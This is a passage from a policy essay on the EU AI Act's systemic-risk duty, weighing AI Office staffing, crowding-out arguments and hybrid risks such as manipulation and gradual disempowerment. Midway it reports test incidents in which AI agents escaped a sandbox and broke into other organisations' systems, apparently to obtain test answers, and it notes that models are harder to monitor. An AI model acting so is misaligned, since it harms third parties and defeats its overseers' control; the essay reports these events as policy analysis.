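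Other counts of the unit's staff are slightly lower. When the enforcement powers began in August 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave 36, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, citing Politico, gave 37. In Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, the researcher Théophile Touzet estimated about 35, and the article put the likely need at more than 150. The chairs had asked for 100 people in the unit and 200 for the Act as a whole, so on any of these counts the unit has less than half the staff they requested.

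If 36 people supervise 15 providers, the highest number the chairs assumed, there are 2.4 officials for each provider. If they divide their time equally among the four specified risks, adding discrimination as a fifth would reduce the time for each of the others by 20 percent. Doubling the number of providers would reduce the time for each risk at each provider by 50 percent. The chairs therefore had good reason to write more about the number of providers than about the number of risks.

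The usual reply is that budgets can grow with scope, and the Commission has planned for this at least once. *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the AI Office wanted 53 more people because it expected to take over more of the Act's enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, a scheme for testing AI under supervision. AsiaOne's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reported 38 additional people in July 2026. This is weak evidence of further growth, because the number is so close to the counts of the safety unit that it may refer to the unit itself.

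Hiring is a constraint as well as money. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the office had attracted some excellent technical staff but had not yet hired a head of the safety unit or a lead scientific adviser. According to tportal, the unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. Dagens PS blames rigid EU pay scales, which cannot match private salaries in AI. The chairs had seen the same difficulty and wanted the Commission to copy Britain's AI Security Institute, which pays technical staff far more than government normally does and sends recruiters to California.

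A broader duty could therefore bring in more staff over several years. It would not help officials who have to judge a pathogen evaluation next month, because the number of qualified colleagues is nearly fixed in the short term.

### Whether discrimination takes time from the same people

A broad duty worsens the shortage of pathogen experts only if other risks take up those experts' time. A statistician or an employment lawyer would normally audit hiring software, not a biologist who designs laboratory trials. The AI Office can recruit such people without competing for the few who understand both virology and language models. Both groups do need the same weeks before a release and some of the same colleagues, such as the engineers who run the models and the managers who decide what to investigate. But they can share secure access to the model, so to that extent work on one kind of risk helps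 work on the other.

The best empirical support for the premise about longer lists comes from *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), a study of a broad set of US federal agencies. Agencies with more programmes performed worse, and the analysis suggests that this was largely because their staff had to support people or companies under one programme while restraining the same ones under another.

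Including discrimination in the duty adds little conflict of this kind, because the AI Office restrains the provider whether the risk is discrimination or catastrophe. Conflict is more likely between helping the industry and policing it. The European Commission's organisation chart places the AI Safety unit beside units for excellence in AI and for innovation policy. If the American result also holds in Brussels, it is a better reason to separate promotion from enforcement than to remove discrimination from the duty.

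Separating the duties also has dangers. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) examines US policymakers' decisions to sharpen agencies' missions after the Gulf oil spill and the housing crash. In its formal model, unclear priorities do harm performance, but one organisation with competing missions can do better than two if the tasks need coordination. A formal model cannot show how often this happens, but coordination has some value here because access is shared.

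A clearer order of priority does not remove the problem either. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* warns in its key points that putting some goals first can lead an agency to neglect the others. Lee (2019), a law professor at the University of Southern California, similarly objects to holding agencies to a "core mission" because he thinks it would encourage selective attention. Selective attention may be the purpose of narrowing the duty for someone who cares only about catastrophe, but it is a drawback for anyone else.

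### What the Digital Services Act can show about breadth

The DSA may offer a test, since it already requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess broad categories of systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues list these as illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, risks to public debate and elections, and harm to minors and public well-being. If broad categories lead companies to write generic assessments, the effect should appear in the platforms' reports.

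The scholars Hacker and colleagues review object mainly to the DSA's wording. They say it has an open-ended list instead of a core definition, which leaves its interpretation to political pressure and bargaining with the platforms. Some expect duplicate or conflicting assessments because other laws cover the same risks. These objections are a reason to expect generic reports, but they are not evidence of what the platforms wrote. Finding that out would require comparing the reports to see whether platforms treated narrow categories more specifically than broad ones.

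Even many generic reports would be weak evidence for the dilution argument. The DSA's categories are mostly societal harms, so shallow work on all of them would show that a company can satisfy a vague category with vague work, not that societal harms had displaced catastrophic hazards. Some scholars already fear "risk theatre" under the AI Act, meaning obligations that look strict but have unclear scope. A short list of vaguely defined risks could also lead to that.

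### Where attention actually drifts

The premise about drift assumes that societal harms are easier to measure than catastrophic hazards. Dialect bias is easier to measure than pathogen risk, but the difference does not hold for the two families as a whole. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), a comment on the Code's third draft by a company that hosts openly available models, describes cyber offence as by far the most concrete of the four mandatory risks and one that developers can measure and mitigate. It argues that there is no scientific consensus on what a careful assessment of the other three, CBRN, manipulation and loss of control, would be. If that is right, effort would drift towards cyber offence, which is a catastrophic hazard, and away from manipulation, which is at least partly a societal harm.

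Hugging Face's comment considered loss of control "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard. That view became harder to defend in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face's own systems, as Uuk (2026) recounts in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The comment's point about measurement holds up better, because an incident can prove that a hazard is real without providing a reliable way to test the next model for it.

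Political pressure has also favoured catastrophic hazards. According to Pisonero Hernández, Virkkunen told Parliament that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. If Biber is right that an agency's professions shape its priorities, such a unit will be more likely to neglect harms in hiring than hacking. Dagens PS reports that in August 2026 Laura Lazaro Cabrera of CDT warned the Commission against spending all its supervisory resources on cybersecurity and loss of control. Her warning suggests that discrimination had not been taking over the agenda.

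The drift premise is more convincing if the claim is that cyber offence takes attention from pathogens. Hacking is easier to test for than an engineered epidemic, better suits the skills of the AI Office's staff, and has already produced dramatic incidents, which engineered epidemics have not. But both are catastrophic hazards, so removing discrimination from the duty would not stop this drift. To stop it, the AI Office would have to reserve staff for biology.

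### The cost of missing a catastrophe

The argument that a broad duty takes attention from catastrophe depends on whether a somewhat better chance of catching bias is worth a somewhat higher chance of missing an epidemic. This is harder to judge than which harm is worse, because most people would accept that an epidemic is far worse than any single unfair rejection.

In the ten-person team, the badly chosen reward lowered the chance of finding the dangerous weakness by 34 percentage points and raised the chance of finding the bias by 24. The earlier invented figures assumed an average of 100 deaths a year from the pathogen and 20,000 lost interviews from the hiring tools. If finding a problem always prevents the harm, moving the five people causes 34 more deaths a year and saves about 4,800 interviews, which is a terrible exchange. If the true chance of a release is a hundred times smaller,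 the move causes about one more death every three years, and reasonable people could disagree about whether the exchange is worthwhile.

Severity is still a good reason to protect work on pathogens when the probability is so uncertain. Legislators can protect that work inside a broad duty, and the Code's drafters partly did so by making assessment of the four specified risks mandatory. A provider that is busy with discrimination must still assess the pathogen risk. But the requirement guarantees only that an assessment takes place, and the team with three people left on the pathogen would still produce one. The AI Office has to judge whether that assessment is good enough, and the duty to bring in independent evaluators helps somewhat.

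Narrowing the duty could also reduce political support for it. Pour Demain, for example, wanted both a larger AI Office and a place for fundamental rights in the Code. If a narrower duty lost the AI Office such allies, the office might end up with fewer people to work on catastrophic hazards too. It may need allies soon. Michael McNamara, a Member of the European Parliament, told Dagens PS that the US administration could treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests.

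We don't know how much political support the duty would lose if it were narrowed to catastrophic hazards. Regulating those hazards has its own supporters, and recent incidents have probably added to them. Uuk reports that Voss, a conservative, criticised the Commission's enforcement after the summer's hacking cases and complained about how it handles the Act's rules on losing control of models. The political objection to narrowing the duty is plausible, but there is less evidence for it than for the staffing figures.

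### The AI Office, large providers and small providers

The premise of limited effort clearly holds for the AI Office in the short run. A longer list of risks spreads its staff more thinly, though less than applying the same list to more companies would. The office also has work beyond catastrophe and discrimination. According to Mondaq, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data in its first round of formal requests. The premise about drift looks wrong for the office, at least with regard to discrimination.

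The argument that effort is limited is much weaker for large providers. A company that spends billions on developing models can hire a separate team to assess discrimination, and if it takes people from the team assessing pathogen risks instead, that is mostly its choice. Its main constraint is time before release, since both teams need the finished model in the same weeks. The AI Office could reduce the risk that large providers neglect catastrophic hazards by asking them how many people worked on each risk and for how long.

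The argument is strongest for a small provider, whose entire safety staff might be ten evaluators. The chairs expected the duty to cover few such companies. Hugging Face disagreed, because small teams increasingly build models that match the best, often from openly available parts. It expected the largest developers to manage results "somewhat thematically related" to the mandatory risks, while small and open developers would find the task impossible.

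The third draft of the Code had already taken discrimination off the mandatory list, and Hugging Face wanted CBRN, manipulation and loss of control to become optional too, at least until the Code's next review. Limited effort is a reason to shorten the list, but it does not determine which risks to remove, and a small company may well prefer to drop those that need a laboratory to assess.

The final Code's recitals say that simplified ways of complying should be possible for small and medium-sized companies, and they encourage signatories to share evaluation methods and infrastructure. Bias tests are well suited to sharing because they need no dangerous materials and publishing the method does not help anyone build a weapon. If larger companies or the AI Office maintained a good test for dialect bias that any provider could run, a small team could assess that part of discrimination risk in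 a few days and spend most of the year on pathogen risk.

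## The argument that catastrophe crowds out present harms

The crowding-out argument also starts from limited attention, but it predicts that companies will neglect societal harms rather than catastrophic hazards. On this view, catastrophic hazards get the attention because they are vivid and fit the safety frameworks companies already have. Companies then skip whatever the rules leave to their judgement, which is mostly societal harms. As a result, people lose protection from harms that are happening now in exchange for protection from catastrophes that may never happen.

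*Nature*'s editors made this complaint in 2023, before the Code existed, when they urged readers to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers that line. CDT Europe gave the clearest version of the complaint about general-purpose models in its December 2024 comments on the Code's first draft.

### The case against the first draft

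Discrimination was still on the mandatory list at that point, but it came last, and the list began with cyber offence and CBRN. CDT Europe expected providers to concentrate on whatever the Code highlighted, and it called the drafters' priorities "backwards".

The group's reasoning depends on marginal risk, the extra danger that a model adds to what people can already do with other technology. A search engine and a textbook already help a would-be poisoner, so a chatbot matters only if it helps him noticeably more. The group cited two reviews from 2024, one by a US government agency, and found no clear evidence that current or imminent models added much danger in weapons or hacking. It considered loss of control too vaguely defined to evaluate. However, it could cite research on bias in existing models, including an audit of how GPT treated race and gender in hiring. It therefore argued that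 devoting a lot of resources to the less certain risks would be "a poor allocation of providers' limited capacities", especially for small companies and open-source projects.

Marginal risk is the right comparison, but a lack of evidence for a large marginal risk does not show that the risk is small. The duty also applies to future models, and a review of 2024 models reveals little about those of 2026. The group asked the drafters to weigh probability and severity openly, though most of its criticism was about probability.

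CDT Europe asked the drafters to add privacy, mass surveillance and abuse images to the list, and to widen the entry on discrimination by deleting the words "large-scale" and "illegal". It feared that "large-scale" would lead providers to overlook small minorities, whom discrimination law exists to protect. It did not ask the drafters to remove anything. These requests are hard to reconcile with the premise that providers have limited capacity. If providers have so little time, covering more risks must leave them less time for the others, and the group did not specify how much less work on weapons or cyber-attacks it would accept.

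The request about privacy has some support in the Act. The group cited research finding that models memorise significantly more of their training data as their capacity grows. That data includes personal information, so an advanced model might leak more of it than a weak one. On the level reading of "specific to", privacy may therefore qualify as a systemic risk more easily than discrimination, for which the evidence on model size is mixed.

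The group also proposed that the drafters either rank the listed risks from least to most speculative or state that the order meant nothing. This ranking would not favour societal harms as such, because a catastrophic hazard would move up the list as evidence for it accumulated.

### Whether warnings of catastrophe lower concern about present harms

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the popular version of the argument into steps. They use "existential risk" mainly to mean the risk of human extinction. Critics believe that talk of this risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and turns public discussion and legislation towards future AI. The critics conclude that such talk distracts from the harms of today's AI.

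The authors ask whether each supposed effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it distracts anyone from present harms. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and more money could pay for work on both kinds of harm. Executives are prominent in the debate, but academics, politicians and civil-society figures signed the same public warning about extinction. One author works at the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in this dispute, but the demand for evidence of a cause is fair.

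Researchers can test one link in this argument directly by showing people warnings about extinction and asking what they think of other harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, did this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part more than once. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

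Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductory texts. One group read about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate risks, and the third about its benefits. A fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

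As expected, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risks, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If catastrophe crowds out present harms, ratings of immediate harms should also have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed after people read the existential headlines. The last column gives P values adjusted for the large number of hypotheses, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant.

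| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, scale of 1–5 | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, scale of 1–5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, scale of 1–10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, scale of 1–10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, scale of 1–10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, scale of 1–10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, scale of 1–10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

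Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is significant. The seventh, a fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms in the second study, narrowly misses significance. It gives the crowding-out argument some support, but the larger third study did not reproduce it. A fall of 0.42 is well outside the 95 percent range implied by the third study's figures, which is about −0.2 to +0.4 points. However, participants in the second study rated one randomly chosen harm, while those in the third rated all of them. A small reduction in concern remains possible.

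The vividness premise is also poorly supported. In the third study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of both about the same. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who include campaigners trying to engage the public with AI, similarly conclude that messages about extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation. They attribute this partly to people's reluctance to think about death and difficulty grasping exponential growth. They find that public concern rises more in response to nearer harms such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health.

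### Why public concern is a poor measure of regulatory effort

On a rating scale, someone who gives discrimination an 8 and loss of control a 5 can read an alarming headline and raise the second score to 6 without lowering the first. The head of the AI Safety unit cannot assign more staff to one risk without taking them from other work. Suppose 6 of the unit's about 40 officials worked on discrimination, and an emergency elsewhere needed all 6 for three months. Work on discrimination would stop, even if every official still considered it just as serious.

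Hoes and Gilardi also measured opinions soon after people had read a few headlines, and years of lobbying, conferences and specialist hiring may shape a regulator's priorities differently. The headlines were about existential threats, whereas the Code's specified risks include cyber-attacks and fraud-like manipulation that would not threaten human survival.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction, judging that the experiments count against the claim that individuals are distracted but leave open what happens to agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. An agenda could do this without changing anyone's opinion, by determining which questions a regulator asks and which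 experts it hires.

Some evidence about hiring comes from figures Virkkunen gave Parliament, which put the AI Safety unit at just under 30 percent of the AI Office's staff. Pisonero Hernández reports that Virkkunen was responding to a member who asked, after revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, whether the EU had the technical capacity to supervise advanced models. This suggests that officials hear concerns about cyber capabilities from Parliament as well as from the companies. But the unit's size doesn't show how its staff divide their time between risks, and the other 100 or so people in the office may do some work on societal harms.

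### What companies do when the choice is theirs

Before the final Code, some evidence supported the claim that providers neglect any risk they are allowed to neglect. In their joint letter of 2025, the rights groups found that all but one of the industry frameworks behind the third draft failed to deal meaningfully with human rights. But companies wrote those frameworks when they had no obligation to look for such risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Mistral have since signed the safety chapter, which requires them to look for these risks.

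A researcher could test the claim directly by examining the frameworks and model reports these five companies have produced under the Code. The researcher would look for which risks each company listed beyond the four specified ones, which of those it ruled out and why, and especially whether it assessed discrimination or privacy as a systemic risk. The joint letter's count cannot answer these questions because it predates the final Code. The claim therefore remains neither proven nor disproven for these five companies.

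Published documents alone might not be enough to settle whether catastrophic risks crowd out present harms. The European Commission tells companies to submit their frameworks and model reports through EU SEND, a confidential platform, and the Code only requires them to publish summaries. If a summary did not mention discrimination, the company might never have listed it as a risk, which would breach the Code. It might instead have listed discrimination and ruled it out, which might comply with the Code. Or it might have assessed discrimination and left the result out of the public version, in which case the crowding-out argument would be wrong about that company.

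METR's template shows what a company might write, but it is not evidence of what any company does. Its examples of further risks include the concentration of power and threats to free expression and economic security, but not discrimination or privacy. Bias appears later, among the model tendencies that the company takes into account. Under the template, the company also explains in its model cards, the documents that describe each model, which risks it considered and why it included or excluded them. If companies published such explanations, outsiders could assess their search for risks.

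Companies' actions in other areas suggest that freedom of choice only partly explains the neglect. CDT Europe said in its submission that many AI developers had voluntarily committed to principles on image-based sexual abuse, which require them to invest in prevention and report on it. Anthropic's researchers studied bias in their models before any EU law required it. Commitments and research papers fall far short of a full risk assessment, but they are more than the argument would lead one to expect.

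Companies also neglect legal requirements. Under the Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that many had published only sketchy information, or none. Making work on discrimination mandatory again would therefore not guarantee that companies do it well. They would also need to expect the AI Office to check.

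### Whether the catastrophic hazards are still speculative

The crowding-out argument contrasts present harms with possible future ones. This contrast became much weaker for cyber offence and loss of control in the summer of 2026.

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, an agent found a previously unknown flaw in the test environment and used it to reach the internet. The models then broke into Hugging Face's production systems, apparently to find the solution to the test instead of working it out. ECO reports that more than 700 agents were involved. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions and found that its customers' other models and datasets were unaffected.

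Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' production systems. Someone had misconfigured the test environments, leaving them connected to the internet. The models got in through weak passwords and unprotected access points, without needing unknown flaws. The two cases differ as evidence of capability, because OpenAI's models overcame a barrier while Anthropic's mostly took advantage of careless security. In both, models acted against real targets when their developers intended them to stay inside a test.

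In 2026, OpenAI also placed a model at the Critical level for cyber capability under its own safety framework. The rating is the company's judgement of what the model could do, so it is evidence of a hazard but not of a harm.

These events don't show that CDT Europe was wrong in December 2024, because the group was writing about models that existed then or were about to appear, and the incidents involved newer models more than a year and a half later. But its assessment of cyber risk is now out of date. The group ranks risks by the strength of the evidence, and by that rule cyber offence would now rank much closer to discrimination.

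The rule would not move every catastrophic hazard up. A break-in at a software company suggests a higher risk of an engineered epidemic only insofar as it is a general sign that models are becoming more capable and harder to contain. A model that breaks out of a test is also still far from being one that nobody can shut down. The known damage was small compared with the large-scale attacks the Code covers. For biological weapons, the contrast between documented and possible harm is about as strong as it was when the group wrote.

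The incidents show that cyber offence is already a present problem, which a regulator would neglect by postponing work on it. This undermines the easier version of the argument, in which a regulator could postpone work on catastrophic hazards until there is evidence of them. Even a purely speculative hazard might deserve priority if it were grave enough.

### What the AI Office has asked about

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents providers. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the safety questions were mainly about preventing people or AI from stealing a model, and she did not mention discrimination or privacy. The Commission also asked how much access companies give outside evaluators and what they do with outside safety advice.

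The requests followed break-ins over the summer. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) links the requests to hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. According to Hardwareluxx, Euronews reported in October that the Commission considered the companies' voluntary accounts of the incidents inadequate. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) described the Commission's action as an investigation, but a month later Virkkunen was still describing investigations as a possible next step, so "questioning" is more accurate.

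According to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been, what kind had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices. Uuk adds that the Commission asked about reports that the newest models are technically harder to monitor. Virkkunen said that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

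The Commission also acted on present harms in 2026, but under other rules.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Law | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Formal investigation of X | DSA | Sexualised images made with Grok |
| August | Requests to providers of advanced models | AI Act | Security, outside testing and monitoring |
| August | Requests to more than 30 companies | AI Act | Copyright and training data |
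| November | Further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic | AI Act | Break-ins by models under test |
| December | Requests to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta | DSA | "Nudification" apps |

The December requests went out on the day the ban on AI systems for making non-consensual intimate images took effect. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission asked the companies what they had done to stop such apps from spreading. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum fine for a provider that breaches the systemic-risk duty. Concern about catastrophe clearly did not stop legislators from treating this harm as serious.

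None of these five steps was about discrimination, even though the Commission had named threats to fundamental rights among the risks that providers must address. This is the best evidence for the crowding-out argument, but it has limits. The Commission has not published the letters, and the extra questions about Article 55 that Mätzler mentions may have included a request for companies to list all the systemic risks they had identified. Questions about outside testing and monitoring could also reveal any work a company had done on discrimination. The AI Office had held its enforcement powers for only three weeks when it sent the first requests.

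The requests also had limited legal force at first. They were titled "Simple request for information", and according to Euractiv, a company that ignored one would receive another before it risked a fine for not answering. By November, according to Virkkunen, all the companies had replied and her officials were analysing the answers. If those answers contain nothing on discrimination and the Commission does not ask why, the evidence for crowding out will be considerably stronger.

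### Sudden and visible harms against slow and hidden ones

The pattern of enforcement suggests that regulators act on problems that are easy to recognise from a single case, which is a somewhat different explanation from the crowding-out argument. The AI Office reacted to break-ins because they had happened and because companies had to report them. Euronext quotes an official as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic informed the Commission before the incidents became public. The sexualised images made with Grok, a societal harm, also led to an investigation within weeks of causing a scandal.

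Biased hiring tools rarely produce a clear incident. One rejected applicant is not enough to prove bias, and the provider may never learn that its model was involved. A regulator that works mainly from incident reports and press coverage will therefore neglect discrimination, even if none of its staff are concerned about extinction. It will also neglect biological weapons until there is an incident involving them. Removing catastrophic hazards from the duty would not fix either problem.

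The law on hiring tools does not yet fill the gap. The Act's rules on high-risk uses, which include recruitment, would require the makers and users of hiring software to manage its risks, but legislators have postponed these rules to December 2027. Uuk reports that the Commission is still collecting comments on a template that certain users of high-risk systems will need for assessing effects on fundamental rights. The rules on high-risk uses belong to a different part of the Act, so their delay does not prove that concern about catastrophe displaced concern about discrimination. The delay does make the AI Office's silence on discrimination more harmful in the meantime, although ordinary discrimination and data-protection law still applies.

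Rights groups have gained some influence over what the AI Office hears. In November the Act's Advisory Forum, which brings outside views to the Commission, elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe as one of its two chairs. The office also has a new complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for firms that build products on general-purpose models, which a software company could use if it noticed dialect bias in the model behind its hiring tool. But according to Uuk, the AI Office's review of technological developments at the meeting where Lázaro Cabrera was elected covered capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research.

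Complaints would help only with bias that someone has noticed. To find other bias, the AI Office would have to question developers before an incident occurred. The Code already lets it request the records in which each signatory explains why it did or did not treat discrimination and privacy as systemic risks. A few officials could compare the five large developers' explanations within weeks, without taking the unit's cyber specialists away from the break-ins.

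## Risks that belong to both kinds

The arguments about attention assume that a regulator can tell societal harms from catastrophic hazards. An unfair ranking of job applicants is clearly a societal harm and an engineered pathogen is clearly a catastrophic hazard, but harmful manipulation, the slow loss of human influence over society, and the concentration of power are much harder to classify. These cases are the strongest argument for a single duty, because a law that divided risks into two categories might misplace some of the most serious ones or leave them out.

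### Harmful manipulation

In the European Commission's text of the safety chapter, harmful manipulation is the only specified risk whose description mentions fundamental rights. It means using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to distort the beliefs or behaviour of either a large population or a few high-stakes decision-makers. A model that nudges millions of voters does a little harm to each, most of whom never notice, while one that persuades a single engineer to hand over the controls of a power grid could cause sudden mass harm. Manipulation could also lead to loss of control if a model with harmful aims persuaded the people auditing it.

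*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how persuasive models have become. The team, mostly from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI model without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and a control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

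The human persuaders had strong incentives, including the chance for all except the random members of the public to win up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of research. Some later returned after training against the AI that had beaten them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion beyond control group (points) | AI's lead (points) |
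|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, while those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave about 7 pence more.

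The AI seems to have won by writing more text, faster. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A provider could in principle impose the same limit as a safeguard, but many users want long, quick, detailed answers from a chatbot.

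Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and participants were barely more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of its claims were wrong. But Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether newer models' falsehoods convince more people than older models' falsehoods do. Evidence that they do would help false statements qualify as a systemic risk on the level reading.

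Manipulation itself fits the level reading more easily. Earlier research found that AI was on average no more persuasive than people, so the risk appears to have grown with capability.

These effects had mostly faded, however, when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The participants were also paid volunteers who texted with strangers and had little at stake. A lasting two-point shift could matter in a close election if a campaign reached enough people, but nobody in these experiments tried to talk an official into something dangerous. The study is therefore much better evidence for the societal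 side of manipulation than for the catastrophic side.

A law that separated societal harms from catastrophic hazards would have to divide manipulation by its target. But the same skill may work on both voters and officials, and a provider would use many of the same tests for both. This overlap is a good reason to keep manipulation under one duty.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) questions the assumption that catastrophes are sudden. Kasirzadeh defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. She calls the risk "decisive" if the catastrophe would come from one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources. The risk is "accumulative" if many smaller disruptions weaken societies until a shock causes a collapse they can't recover from. She compares this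 with climate change, in which each emission is minor but the combined effect may be irreversible.

Her main example is set in 2040. Fake images and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices, governments watch their citizens closely, and automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyber-attack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, people no longer trust what officials tell them, and governments busy with unrest at home cannot organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

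The shock in this story is itself a catastrophic hazard, because the Code's specified risks include large cyber-attacks on critical infrastructure. The societal harms mostly determine whether people can recover from it. This is a good reason to take them seriously, but it does not show that every societal harm could contribute to a collapse. Kasirzadeh says she chose harms that could have large systemic effects, and discrimination appears in her story mainly as profiling by surveillance systems. Biased hiring tools would add to the danger only if they also did something like destroy a minority's trust in public institutions.

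She answers two objections. The first is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can spread. The pandemic supports her point about spread, but it is poor evidence of irreversible collapse, since most societies recovered. The second objection is that nobody can predict how so many small disruptions would combine. She considers this complexity realistic and wants better monitoring and computer simulations. Until researchers have those, a regulator cannot tell how close a society is to collapse, or how much any one model has contributed.

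### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slow catastrophe that needs no final shock. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because none of them can function without human work and thought.
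3. If AI takes over that work, both forms of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. Companies that profit from automation, for example, can spend the money on lobbying for laws that favour more of it.
6. If all three drift away from human interests together, people may lose any real say over their future and eventually struggle even to meet their basic needs.

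People who lose their work to AI could also lose influence over their governments. Governments now need their citizens to earn taxable incomes and to serve as police officers and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. States that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that taxed the profits of AI companies and used automated security forces might need its citizens even less.

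People as a whole could lose influence even if every model did exactly what its user asked. This gradual disempowerment would not meet the Code's definition of loss of control, which is people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, even though Kulveit and colleagues think it could end in human extinction. A provider would have to find the risk through open identification, perhaps as a risk to democratic processes or economic security. The provider could then argue that its own model adds only a little to a trend that thousands of companies and governments are causing.

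Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can corrupt one another, as when the tobacco industry used its wealth to influence both laws and public attitudes. They are answering the objection that people would notice the problem and use one institution to restrain another. A remedy may also move the problem elsewhere. If governments shared out the profits of AI, citizens would depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on their taxes.

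Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds both this account and Kasirzadeh's too mechanical. He argues that they consider only feedback that makes matters worse, and neglect protest, political conflict and other reactions that could slow or reverse the trend. People also act on what they expect, as in a bank run, where customers ruin a healthy bank because they believe it is about to fail. Fear of being replaced could change politics long before AI replaces most workers.

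This is a serious objection to the claim that the slide would be smooth. Kulveit and colleagues explain why resistance might fail, but that is not evidence that it usually would. The EU's ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images is a small example of the reaction Jedlička has in mind. His argument doesn't make the societal and catastrophic families easier to separate, though, because he expects public reactions to bring sudden changes of direction and possibly major conflict. A slow harm could therefore still have a sudden and violent result.

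### Concentration of power

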